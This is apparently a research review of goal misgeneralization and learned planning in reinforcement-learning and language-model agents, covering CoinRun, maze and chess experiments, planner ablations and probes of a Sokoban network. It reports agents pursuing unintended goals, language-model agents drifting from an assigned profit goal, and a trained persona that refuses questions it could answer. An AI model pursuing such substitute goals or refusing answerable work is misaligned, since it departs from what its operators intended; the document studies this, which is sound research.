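An agent playing a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Changing this result took more variation than in CoinRun, because the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. A second maze agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

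In the third game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

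The training method also produces a value function, and in CoinRun its estimates did not match what the agent did. They were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the estimated value peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Ashton and Franklin's test for disappointment, which looks for purpose in an agent's value estimates, would therefore attribute a different goal to this agent than its actions suggest.

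### Shields without monsters

In the monster gridworld of Shah and colleagues, the agent gains a point for each apple it eats and loses one whenever a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield. Collecting a shield earns no points. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

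The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and so put itself in a situation it had hardly ever met in training. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not make this mistake and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

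The agent misgeneralized only partly, since it did shift somewhat towards apples. It also had enough information, because in training it had earned points for apples and never for shields.

This experiment is also close to a devaluation test, in which a rat that kept working for a worthless outcome would be showing a habit. Destroying the last monster makes shields worthless, but Shah and colleagues take the agent's continued pursuit of them as evidence of a goal. The two descriptions can both be right if the first applies to the agent's preference for shields and the second to how it reaches them. The preference is like a habit because it persists after shields become worthless, but shields appear in different places, so no single fixed response would reach them all.

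### How far training has to vary

The 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general threshold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few levels that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute may not be enough. Suppose these levels make up a fraction α of the training levels, and the best result in any level is at most 1. An agent that always pursues the substitute then loses at most α on average. If training can end with any policy whose average result is within ε of the best, it may produce this agent when α is no greater than ε.

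They varied α in three grid games. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games, a version of the cheese maze and a version of keys and chests, kept misgeneralizing until about 10% of levels separated the goals. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Training that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result did better. When the researchers supplied the exact best result for each level, the most flexible version of this method prevented misgeneralization in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. But when the method had to estimate the best result from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests.

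Extra feedback can't help if it never separates the goals either. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, had GPT-4 compare a maze agent's runs and used GPT-4's preferences as a reward for the rest of the training. The agent usually generalized better, but not when the cheese was always in the corner.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether preferences in new environments are consistent. They trained 108 model-free agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and retrained most of them on a second object. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, some with colours and shapes it had never seen. If an agent's preferences are consistent, one score per object should predict its choices:

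P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

In 89.73% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Nothing in training had required such consistent preferences, since these agents had seen only one object at a time. Retrained agents still favoured features of their first goal. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas colour had mattered more in the choice between gem and line, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature agents favour. The agents also shared the same network design and training method.

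A short list of scores that predicts hundreds of choices meets the behavioural definition of a goal, but it doesn't show that the agents compared outcomes. A network with a stronger tendency to approach some shapes than others would choose just as consistently without comparing outcomes.

### Language-model agents

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a test in which a language model, Gopher, had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by asking for the unknown values. All ten examples in its prompt had two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

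Researchers designed that example to go wrong, as they did most of the others, so it provides little evidence of how often such failures occur. One failure took no "coaxing", according to *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. An agent in a three-dimensional world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When its partner took the wrong order, the agent still followed and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses.

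*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on grids drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, the model fetched the key and succeeded in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasteful moves were towards the key. This looks like the behaviour of the keys-and-chests agent, although nobody had trained the model on a shortage of keys. Its tendency to go for the key may have come from its general training or from the prompt, which explained what keys do.

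Other failures look more like a response to a cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to answer questions with tools, and planted phrases that appeared with a tool during training but were unrelated to whether it was needed. The phrases later raised unnecessary use of the tool by up to 39%, but only in models that had already learned to use it reliably. This agrees with Langosco and colleagues' prediction that an agent must have robust capabilities before it can misgeneralize a goal.

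A language model's goal can also change with the text in its context. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift, gave agents a temporary goal that served their original one, and found that the longer they pursued the temporary goal, the further they strayed from the original afterwards. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents under pressure kept to the goal of maximizing a fund's profits, but often abandoned it when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted. A tester therefore has to vary the history in the model's context, as well as the environment, before attributing a stable goal to it.

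### Unable or uninterested

An agent that misses the coin may be unable to reach it. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which isn't evidence about its goal. Following a bad partner all the way round an obstacle course is evidence of the agent's goal, because it takes skill.

One check is to measure how well the agent achieves the substitute goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this, and their misgeneralizing agents scored highly. Another check is to change the environment without making it harder. GPT-OSS-20B made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, which might be mistaken for a weaker goal, but it did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid or swapped its start and goal positions. Capability-adjusted measures, such as the one by Everitt and colleagues, are also meant to distinguish a weaker goal from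 a lack of ability.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) removed the confound by keeping the questions identical. They taught a small language model to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions labelled B, but the training had selected Alice, who refuses them. The experiment shows only that such a failure is possible, because the researchers had installed both characters, and refusing questions with a particular label hardly counts as a goal.

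The quick-retraining criterion from *Goal Misgeneralization* can be used more widely. If a copy of the CoinRun agent learned to fetch coins after a few levels, the original evidently had most of the ability already. But retraining can also teach an ability that was missing, so it is hard to say how quickly the copy must learn to show that the original had it. The researchers call their criterion provisional.

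### Is "go right" a goal or a habit?

None of the game-playing agents had a planning scaffold, yet each consistently steered towards the same kind of target in levels it had never seen. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can happen without a mesa-optimizer, and that their experiments do not demonstrate one. The agents' consistency supports the behavioural view to the extent that "it wants to reach the corner" predicts the mouse's path in a new maze and a list of its past moves does not. It is weaker evidence that a goal can exist without planning, because nobody had ruled out a learned planner inside these networks.

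The CoinRun agent may also have no goal at all, only a habit of moving right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a rule that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. In levels with randomly placed coins, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the rule 55.50%. The researchers thought the agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin just behind it.

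These figures show that the agent was ignoring the coin. They don't rule out another target, because they count coins and not how often each agent reached the end of the level. The test with the passable wall rules out the goal of touching the wall, but it can't distinguish an agent that wants to be as far right as possible from one that moves right by habit, because both would go through.

Blocking the usual route would separate the two. A tester could build levels where a barrier closes the direct way and the only path to the right-hand end starts by going left. An agent with the goal should take the detour, while one with only the habit should keep pushing at the barrier. The test needs two controls:

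- Some levels should have the same barrier and a leftward path that leads nowhere. An agent that backs away whenever it is stuck would go left in both kinds of level, but one that is heading for the far end should do so mainly when the path gets there.
- A copy of the agent should get brief training with coins at the end of leftward detours. If the copy learns quickly, a failure by the original is unlikely to be a lack of skill.

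The whole detour should also fit on the screen. An agent without memory might turn right again once it can no longer see the barrier, even if its goal is to reach the far end.

The maze agent has in effect passed part of this test. Its mazes have only one route between any two squares, and the route to the upper right corner often leads down or left for a while. An agent that only went up and right would get stuck at the first dead end. Habit is therefore a much less plausible explanation for the maze agent's behaviour than for the CoinRun agent's, even though the two experiments have the same design and are usually cited together as examples of the same thing.

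The agent in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) is at the other extreme, because its whole policy is a decision tree that people can read. It learned to cross a grid where the lava and the goal square never moved. The tree solved that grid, but anyone reading it could see that the agent had not learned the general goal.

A tester can keep a language-model agent's situation fixed and change its stated goal. In an example from *EVOKE* (2026), an agent at an online checkout should place the order if its goal is to buy now and go back to the cart if its goal is to revise the selection. An agent trained with one goal per situation may have learned only which action usually comes next. If it changes its action correctly when the goal changes, its choice must depend on the goal as well as the page.

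Neither test can show that an agent has a planner. The charger with the larger table would respond correctly to a new set point, and *Portia* spiders make detours without planning a route. An agent that took the leftward path would have shown that its behaviour is directed at the far end of the level, but it might have found the way without predicting where any of its moves would lead.

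## Removing the planner

A detour can't show whether an agent planned it, but if the agent has a planning scaffold, a tester can find out what planning contributes by an *ablation*, which means disabling part of a system to see what changes. The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose situations in which the planner's goal and some plausible alternative call for different actions.
2. Run the complete agent, and record which outcome it steers towards and how often it gets there.
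3. Switch off the scaffold without retraining the network, and run the network in the same situations.
4. Compare which outcomes the two versions pursue, as well as how often they succeed.

Most published ablations compare only task success. A lower score can mean that the network is less capable or that it is pursuing a different goal, so the tester also has to look at what the network does when it fails.

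| Without the planner, the network… | This suggests that… | It does not show that… |
|---|---|---|
| competently pursues the same goal | the policy is enough to carry the goal | the planner's goal had no effect |
| fails, with no pattern in its errors | the agent relied on the planner for ability | the goal has gone |
| fails, with errors that lean one way | the network has a different preference or lacks some information | the network has a different goal |
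| competently pursues a different goal | the complete agent's goal depended on the planner | the network has no goal |

If the network keeps pursuing the same goal after the planner is removed, that doesn't prove the planner was idle. Both may have had the same goal, and the planner may have been able to redirect the agent. To check for this, a tester can give the planner a new target while it is still attached and see whether the agent pursues it.

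The most informative result is that the agent competently pursues a different goal, because a lack of skill can't explain it. Suppose an engineer attaches a planner with a set point of 30 to the table charger, and the planner makes the choices whenever it is switched on. The battery then stays between 28 and 32. If the engineer switches the planner off when the charge is 28, the table recharges six times in a row, to 52, and then holds the battery between 49 and 53. The target of 30 was evidently in the planner. Someone who thinks that only planners have goals would say that the agent lost its goal, and someone who thinks goals are patterns in behaviour would say that it switched to another, but both would agree that removing the planner changed the level of charge the table maintains.

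### A table copied from a planner

A policy can also learn from a planner and then replace it. Suppose an engineer watches the planning charger, with its usual set point of 50, and copies its choices at charge levels from 46 to 53 into a table. The entries for 46 to 48 are "recharge", and those for 49 to 53 are "wait". The engineer has no record of the planner's choices at other levels, so they fill those entries with "wait" and then remove the planner.

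At first the charge cycles between 48 and 52, as before. The copy also passes the earlier lamp test, because the charge never falls below 46 there. Then someone draws the battery down to 40.

| Charge after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning charger | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 48 | 52 |
| Copied table | 40 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 33 | 32 |

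The planning charger recharges three times and resumes its cycle, while the copy waits until the battery is flat. The copy would have responded correctly if the shock had raised the charge to 90 instead, because waiting is the right action at that level.

The copy fails in one direction because of how the engineer filled the blanks, not because it aims for an empty battery. If someone raises the charge from 30 to 47, the copy recharges and goes back to regulating, which it would not do if it were trying to run the battery down. If the engineer had filled the blanks with "recharge" instead, the copy would have recovered from 40 but would have filled the battery completely after a shock to 60. In a trained network, the equivalent of filling the blanks is how the network generalizes to situations it never met.

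The copy failed because of the situations it had learned from, not because it was a table. A complete table can match the planning charger everywhere.

### What search leaves behind in a network

*Distillation* means training a policy to reproduce the choices of a planner or of a stronger system. AlphaZero distils its own search throughout training, as does its successor MuZero, which learns a model of the environment instead of receiving the rules.

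In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) ran MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9-by-9 board. They allowed full tree search at some stages and not at others. On their scale, a network with random weights scores 0% and the complete system scores 100%.

| Where MuZero used full search | Median score |
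|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to learn, and not at all to act) | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To work out what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

The agent that scored 90.3% had its planner removed after training, so it learned with search but acted without it. Search during training added 43.6 points, while search after training added only 9.7. Search after training made a large difference in only two of the eight tasks, Go and Acrobot (swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright). In the other six, the trained policy alone could do most of what the complete system did.

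These scores measure reward, so they can't show whether the weaker Go player was trying to do anything different. MuZero's goal is also harder to locate. The planning charger's target is in its planner, but MuZero's search has no target of its own and looks for actions that lead to high rewards and values, as predicted by the network. Switching off the search therefore leaves these predictions in the network, but they no longer affect the choice of action.

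The search also depends on the policy. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the normal search with breadth-first search, which examines every possible action in turn, performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model. They suggest that the network's value estimates were unreliable for actions its policy rarely takes, which the normal search mostly avoids because the policy guides it. In a system like this, the goal may not lie in the planner alone or the policy alone.

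### Chess networks without their search

The loss is larger in chess. Ruoss and colleagues repeated their AlphaZero comparison with Leela Chess Zero, with the network again playing its most probable move when the search was off. They also gave each version 10,000 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was right.

| | Rating with search | Rating without | Puzzles with search | Puzzles without |
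|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2470 | 1777 | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Leela | 2858 | 2292 | 99.6% | 88.6% |

A difference of 200 rating points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), which introduced the Go program AlphaGo Zero. By the usual formula, Leela's 566-point difference means that the version with search would score about 96% in a match against the network alone. But the network is still rated 2292, which a player can't reach without playing to win, so it seems to have kept the goal and lost some of the ability. Ratings can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the bad moves have anything in common.

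In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked for a pattern in the mistakes of a Leela network. They gave it puzzles with one clearly winning move and worked out which move it would have played if its computation had stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 positions in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these positions, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. But the search that produces Leela's training data, run on the same positions, preferred the winning move in 99.4% of them.

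So the errors lean towards safe play. The 68.3% alone would be weak evidence, since most legal moves in a typical position are quiet and so are most random mistakes. An ordinary sample of puzzles gives a better comparison: 57% of those the network had found and then dropped involved a sacrifice, against 26% of those it solved. In 97.0% of the 8,648 cases, the network's own value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose, so it had not simply misjudged the positions.

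Sandmann and colleagues attribute the errors to a learned preference for safety, which would be sensible in most of the games the network trained on. That preference is about how to win, and showing that safety is a goal in itself would take more evidence. A tester could check, for instance, whether the network gives up pieces it could keep in order to shelter a king that isn't in danger.

### How copying can change the goal

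A network that learns from a planner can also end up with a slightly different goal because of how its training examples are labelled. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it outputs the number of moves to mate. Ruoss and colleagues converted every such output to a winning chance of 100%, so their network learned to value a mate in three and a mate in five equally. The network was very good at reaching won positions, but in overwhelmingly won ones it sometimes chose among the winning moves more or less at random. It has no memory of its earlier moves, so it could start one plan and then switch to another, and it occasionally drew or even lost.

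For games against people and bots, the researchers added a workaround that let Stockfish pick the move if the network gave each of its five best moves a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The network's rating of 2895 against people therefore comes from a system that could use a planner to finish won games. The rating also depends heavily on the opponents, as the same network was rated 2299 in a tournament of chess programs.

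Newer networks play better without search than older ones did. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained one on games that Leela had played against itself with search. In a tournament that fixed the older network's rating at 2299, the new network reached 2374 by playing its most probable move and 2466 by planning one move ahead. Search is still useful. Putting the same network into the complete Leela engine made the engine more than 100 points stronger, and versions of Leela with networks of this design have beaten Stockfish in several computer tournaments.

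Copying a search is still not the best way for a network to prepare to play without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, give two reasons. First, the network learns to match how often the search examined each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search. For example, the search may favour a sacrifice that is wrong for a player that won't find the follow-up. Second, the network learns from positions that arise when both sides search, but it soon reaches other kinds of position when it plays without search. The copied table had the same problem, because the planner never let the charge fall to 40 while the engineer was watching.

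Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained the Chessformer network further by having it play against itself without search. After about 2,000 training steps, its score on a large set of puzzles had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength was the same or slightly higher. Another copy, which they trained on puzzles alone, improved the most at puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points. A tester who measured ability only by puzzles would have wrongly concluded that this copy was the better player.

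### New rules for a copied player

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to copy Stockfish's preferred moves. In a tournament of ordinary chess against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six. In Chess960, which has the same aim but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, it came fifth, though 99.36% of its moves were still legal. The Stockfish versions had an advantage because they search from the current position, whereas the network relies on what it learned from ordinary games.

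In Horde, the aim changes as well. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. Ordinary Stockfish can't play this variant because it looks for checkmate, so the researchers used a version with the variant's rules built in. The network came last. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and about 45 of 250 as Black. (The text of the paper gives 76 wins for Black, but the table of results implies that 76 is the total for both colours.)

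The wins as Black do not show that the network had adopted the new goal. Its input did not indicate that the goal had changed, and a good player of ordinary chess takes undefended pawns anyway, which happens to serve the new goal in Horde. The researchers could give the search engine a new goal by changing its rules, but the network had no input for a goal. It could have had such an input, like the larger table that takes the battery's set point as an input, if its training had covered games with different goals.

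### Pushing blocks with and without a planner

In robot control, removing a planner sometimes helps. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied planners that use a learned model to search for actions whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal. In one simulation, PushT, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into place and then finish in the right spot itself. A search that started from similar stretches of past demonstrations solved 80 of 96 tasks with one model and 79 with another. A policy trained on the same demonstrations, with no planner, solved 41.

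This comparison does not cleanly remove the planner, so it doesn't show that planning doubled the success rate. The policy learned from the demonstrations, not the planner, and its only inputs are the pusher's current and target positions. It gets no information about the block, so it could easily fail to put the block in place whatever its goal was.

Another method without a planner shows how missing information can look like a different goal. It finds the 30 demonstrations that best match the pusher's start and finish, averages their actions and plays back the result. In 96 further tasks, the pusher finished in the right spot 88 times, but the block did so only 60 times. This gap arose because the method selects demonstrations by the pusher's movements alone, but an observer might conclude that its goal gives more weight to the pusher than to the block.

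On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the order reversed. The policy trained on demonstrations solved 128 of 168 tasks, while search that started from demonstrations solved 100 with one model and 102 with the other. Jia and colleagues found that the models made large errors there, and that the search tended to pick the actions the models overrated. In one case, a model predicted that an action would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

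They then produced a similar reversal within PushT by storing one model's numbers with less and less precision. The planner's successes fell from 86 of 96 to none, while the averaging method, which doesn't use the model, stayed at 53. Whether an agent gets worse without its planner therefore depends on how good the planner's model is. If the agent improves without its planner, the planner may still have had the right goal but bad information, like the planning charger with the faulty sensor.

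A tester can also reduce how much a planner searches instead of switching it off. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, gave a PushT planner 4, 8 or 12 rounds of improvement at a single decision and kept everything before and after that decision the same. The planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 runs. All the differences came from one scene, so this is no evidence that extra planning usually hurts. But in that scene, the plans with better predicted results were the ones that failed, as one would expect if the search was exploiting errors in the model.

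### Switching off written reasoning

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and operators can often switch this off. Sandmann and colleagues compare this reasoning to a planning scaffold, describing a reasoning model as a policy that guides a search through possible chains of thought. Reinforcement learning then trains the successful chains back into the model, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search. If the analogy holds, a tester could choose tasks in which two goals call for different actions, run each task many times with reasoning on and off, and interpret the results as they would for a chess engine.

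Switching off a language model's reasoning is only partly like removing AlphaZero's search, which is a separate program. A language model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answer, so switching off the reasoning removes text the model would have read back but leaves the whole network running. The network may still predict consequences internally as it produces each word. An agent that acts in many steps can also plan in the messages it writes between actions, so the tester would have to restrict those too.

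Written reasoning doesn't always determine what a model does. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, skipped the block measurements it had just proposed. If a model makes the same choices with reasoning on and off, its goal may have survived the loss of a planner. Or the reasoning may only have commented on choices the model would have made anyway, in which case turning it off did not remove a planner.

If the agent chooses differently without its planner, that result is also hard to interpret. A model that has learned to reason before every answer is in an unfamiliar situation when it has to answer at once, like the copied table at a charge of 40, and may choose badly for reasons unrelated to its goal. If its developers trained it to answer both with and without reasoning, the tester may be comparing two policies that training shaped separately.

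Reasoning also reminds a model of its task. Suppose a language model is instructed to hold a battery near 50, and it succeeds with reasoning on but recharges at every step with reasoning off. It may need to plan to pursue the goal, or it may only need to repeat the number 50. The tester could replace the reasoning with text of the same length that repeats the target but contains no predictions. If the model then holds the battery near 50, it only needed the reminder.

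If the reminder is not enough, the tester could edit a prediction. At a charge of 45, the model might write that recharging will take the battery to 49. If the tester changes the 49 to 85, a model that relies on its written predictions should wait. If the model recharges anyway, it is choosing on some other basis, so its written reasoning is not the planner the tester was looking for.

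## Looking for a planner inside a model-free policy

An agent that keeps its goal after its planning scaffold is switched off may still be planning, because the network itself may have learned to plan. To find out, researchers have to look for a planning process in the network's weights and activity.

### Hints from a box puzzle

The best evidence comes from Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four target squares on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the level impossible.

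Guez and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on 900,000 Sokoban levels. The version later researchers examined has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each pass called a *tick*. The layers keep a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and carry it from one move to the next.

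The agent solved 99% of ordinary levels it had not seen in training. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%. When Guez and colleagues made the trained agent stand still for a few steps at the start of harder levels, it solved about 5% more of them. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with the extra time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the DRC and found that six idle steps raised its success rate by 4.7%.

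In levels that the agent solved only with the idle steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. The agent sometimes gave itself extra time by walking in a circle before it touched a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Six idle steps at the start removed about 75% of these circles.

A planner would benefit from extra time in this way, but so might a system that doesn't plan. The DRC passes information mostly between neighbouring squares, so it may need more ticks just to combine information from the whole board.

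### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues looked for more direct evidence. They defined planning as forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them, and tested for each part in turn.

To find out whether the DRC forms plans, researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer can be up, down, left, right or never. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, so it had little capacity to compute the answer itself. These probes predicted far better than probes that read the board directly. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

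The researchers looked for signs of evaluation by watching how these routes changed. In one level, the agent replaced a short route for a box with a longer one because the short route was blocked. In another, it swapped the boxes' targets. The researchers also gave the agent five idle steps (15 ticks) in each of 1,000 episodes. On average, the decoded plans matched the agent's later moves better as the ticks went by.

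To test whether the plans influence behaviour, the researchers used *activation interventions*, which change a network's internal activity while it runs. They built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 where the routes led the agent to the boxes and 200 where it pushed a box along them to a target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

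| Route changed | Pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The figures for random patterns are rough, because they average only five patterns with very different success rates. Even so, the probe's patterns did much better than the random ones, especially in the last layer. This is good evidence that the network stores a plan and acts on it.

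The evidence that the DRC evaluates plans is weaker, since it rests largely on examples. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each competing plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in the strict sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value.

In their own interventions on hard standard levels, the researchers could force the network into a worse plan, but once they stopped interfering, in most cases it formed a better one and followed it. This resembles disturbing a regulated quantity, except that the researchers disturbed the plan instead of the boxes. The recovery suggests that the network treats a route as a means and gives it up when a better one is available.

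### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. They studied the network's *channels*. A channel is one of the numbers stored for each square, followed across the whole board. The three layers have 96 channels between them, and 59 of these, the *path channels*, store routes. One path channel, for example, is active at squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The network builds a route as follows:

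1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by activating path channels on nearby squares.
2. Other weights extend these beginnings a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values at the end of a route. The extending weights carry these values back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form. Programmers call this backtracking.
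4. If two routes give different directions for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To check the last step, the researchers used a level with two equally good routes. The network normally settled on one of them within a few steps, but when they cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active.

The extending weights contain part of a model of the game, because they link a push in a given direction to the square where the box will end up. The network also selects between routes, so it seems fair to say it has a learned planner. The planner is unusual because its path channels don't record how long a route is, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training. The network still tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to its target sooner.

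Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the DRC as a mesa-optimizer. That claim is more debatable, because a mesa-optimizer has to represent the objective of its search explicitly. They suggest that the path channels act as a learned value function, but activity in these channels combines where a box should go with how it will get there.

The DRC is therefore a poor example of a goal without planning, even though its training was model-free. It also shows that the lack of a scaffold doesn't rule out a planner in the agents from CoinRun and the cheese maze, though it doesn't show that they have one. The DRC's memory matches the layout of the board, and Sokoban is hard to solve without thinking ahead, so both the network and the game may favour planning more than usual.

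### What is left when the plan is gone

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried removing the plan. At each step, they erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

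The solve rate doesn't measure whether the agent still aimed at the targets, because a level counts as a failure whether the agent puts three boxes on targets and traps the fourth or never touches a box. The ablation also didn't remove all planning. It erased the plan between moves, but the network could still start a new one during the three ticks before each move.

A tester could measure the agent's aim with pairs of easy levels that differ only in where the targets are. For each push, the tester would record whether the box moved closer to a target in the level being played, and whether it moved closer to a square where the other level has a target. The score is the share of pushes that move a box closer to a target in the current level minus the share that move one closer to a target square from the other level. An agent that ignores the targets would score about zero over both levels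 of each pair, even if it generally tended to push boxes in one direction, such as right.

If the ablated agent solved few hard levels but still scored well above zero on this test, it would have kept its aim but lost much of its ability. A score near zero would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have lost its aim or its information about target positions. A probe for those positions could help tell which. A positive score would not be surprising, since the network stores target positions mainly in channels that the ablation leaves intact.

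### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero's network is a less straightforward case because it was trained to match the results of tree search, so any planning inside it may be an imitation of that search.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. The researchers ran Leela's network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for instance with one piece removed, in which it preferred a different move. They then reran the original puzzle, but copied in the network's activity for a single square from the altered version. This technique, called *activation patching*, shows how much the network's choice depends on what it stores for that square.

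One of the most important squares was the destination of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. Patching it in the tenth layer had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, lowered it only to about 37% on average. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

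These puzzles were hard, had a single best line, and were all ones the network solved, so the results don't show that it looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined longer lines and found signs of look-ahead up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though those for the seventh were faint. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. Disrupting squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other, as one would expect if it considers both.

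Cruz acknowledges that this could be either true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. For example, the network may have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces calls for a sacrifice followed by checkmate, and may represent both moves together without working out one from the other. The DRC evidence is stronger on this point because it includes a mechanism that builds the route.

Even a real planner may not determine what the network does. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the puzzles in which Leela's network finds the winning move in an earlier layer but then plays something else. The look-ahead still worked, and probes predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the puzzles the network solved. When the researchers altered the network's activity to reduce its preference for safe play, the network found the winning move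 in 71.7% of these puzzles. Anyone who finds a planner in a network therefore still has to check how much it influences the final choice before attributing the network's goal to it.

### Foraging in an open world

In Sokoban and chess, the player sees the whole board. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in an agent that sees only a small part of its surroundings. The agent lives in an arena of 96 by 96 squares and sees the 9 by 11 squares around it. It must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. By their formula, it earns 0.5 points for each step on which its health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. It therefore regulates four quantities, much as the chargers regulate one.

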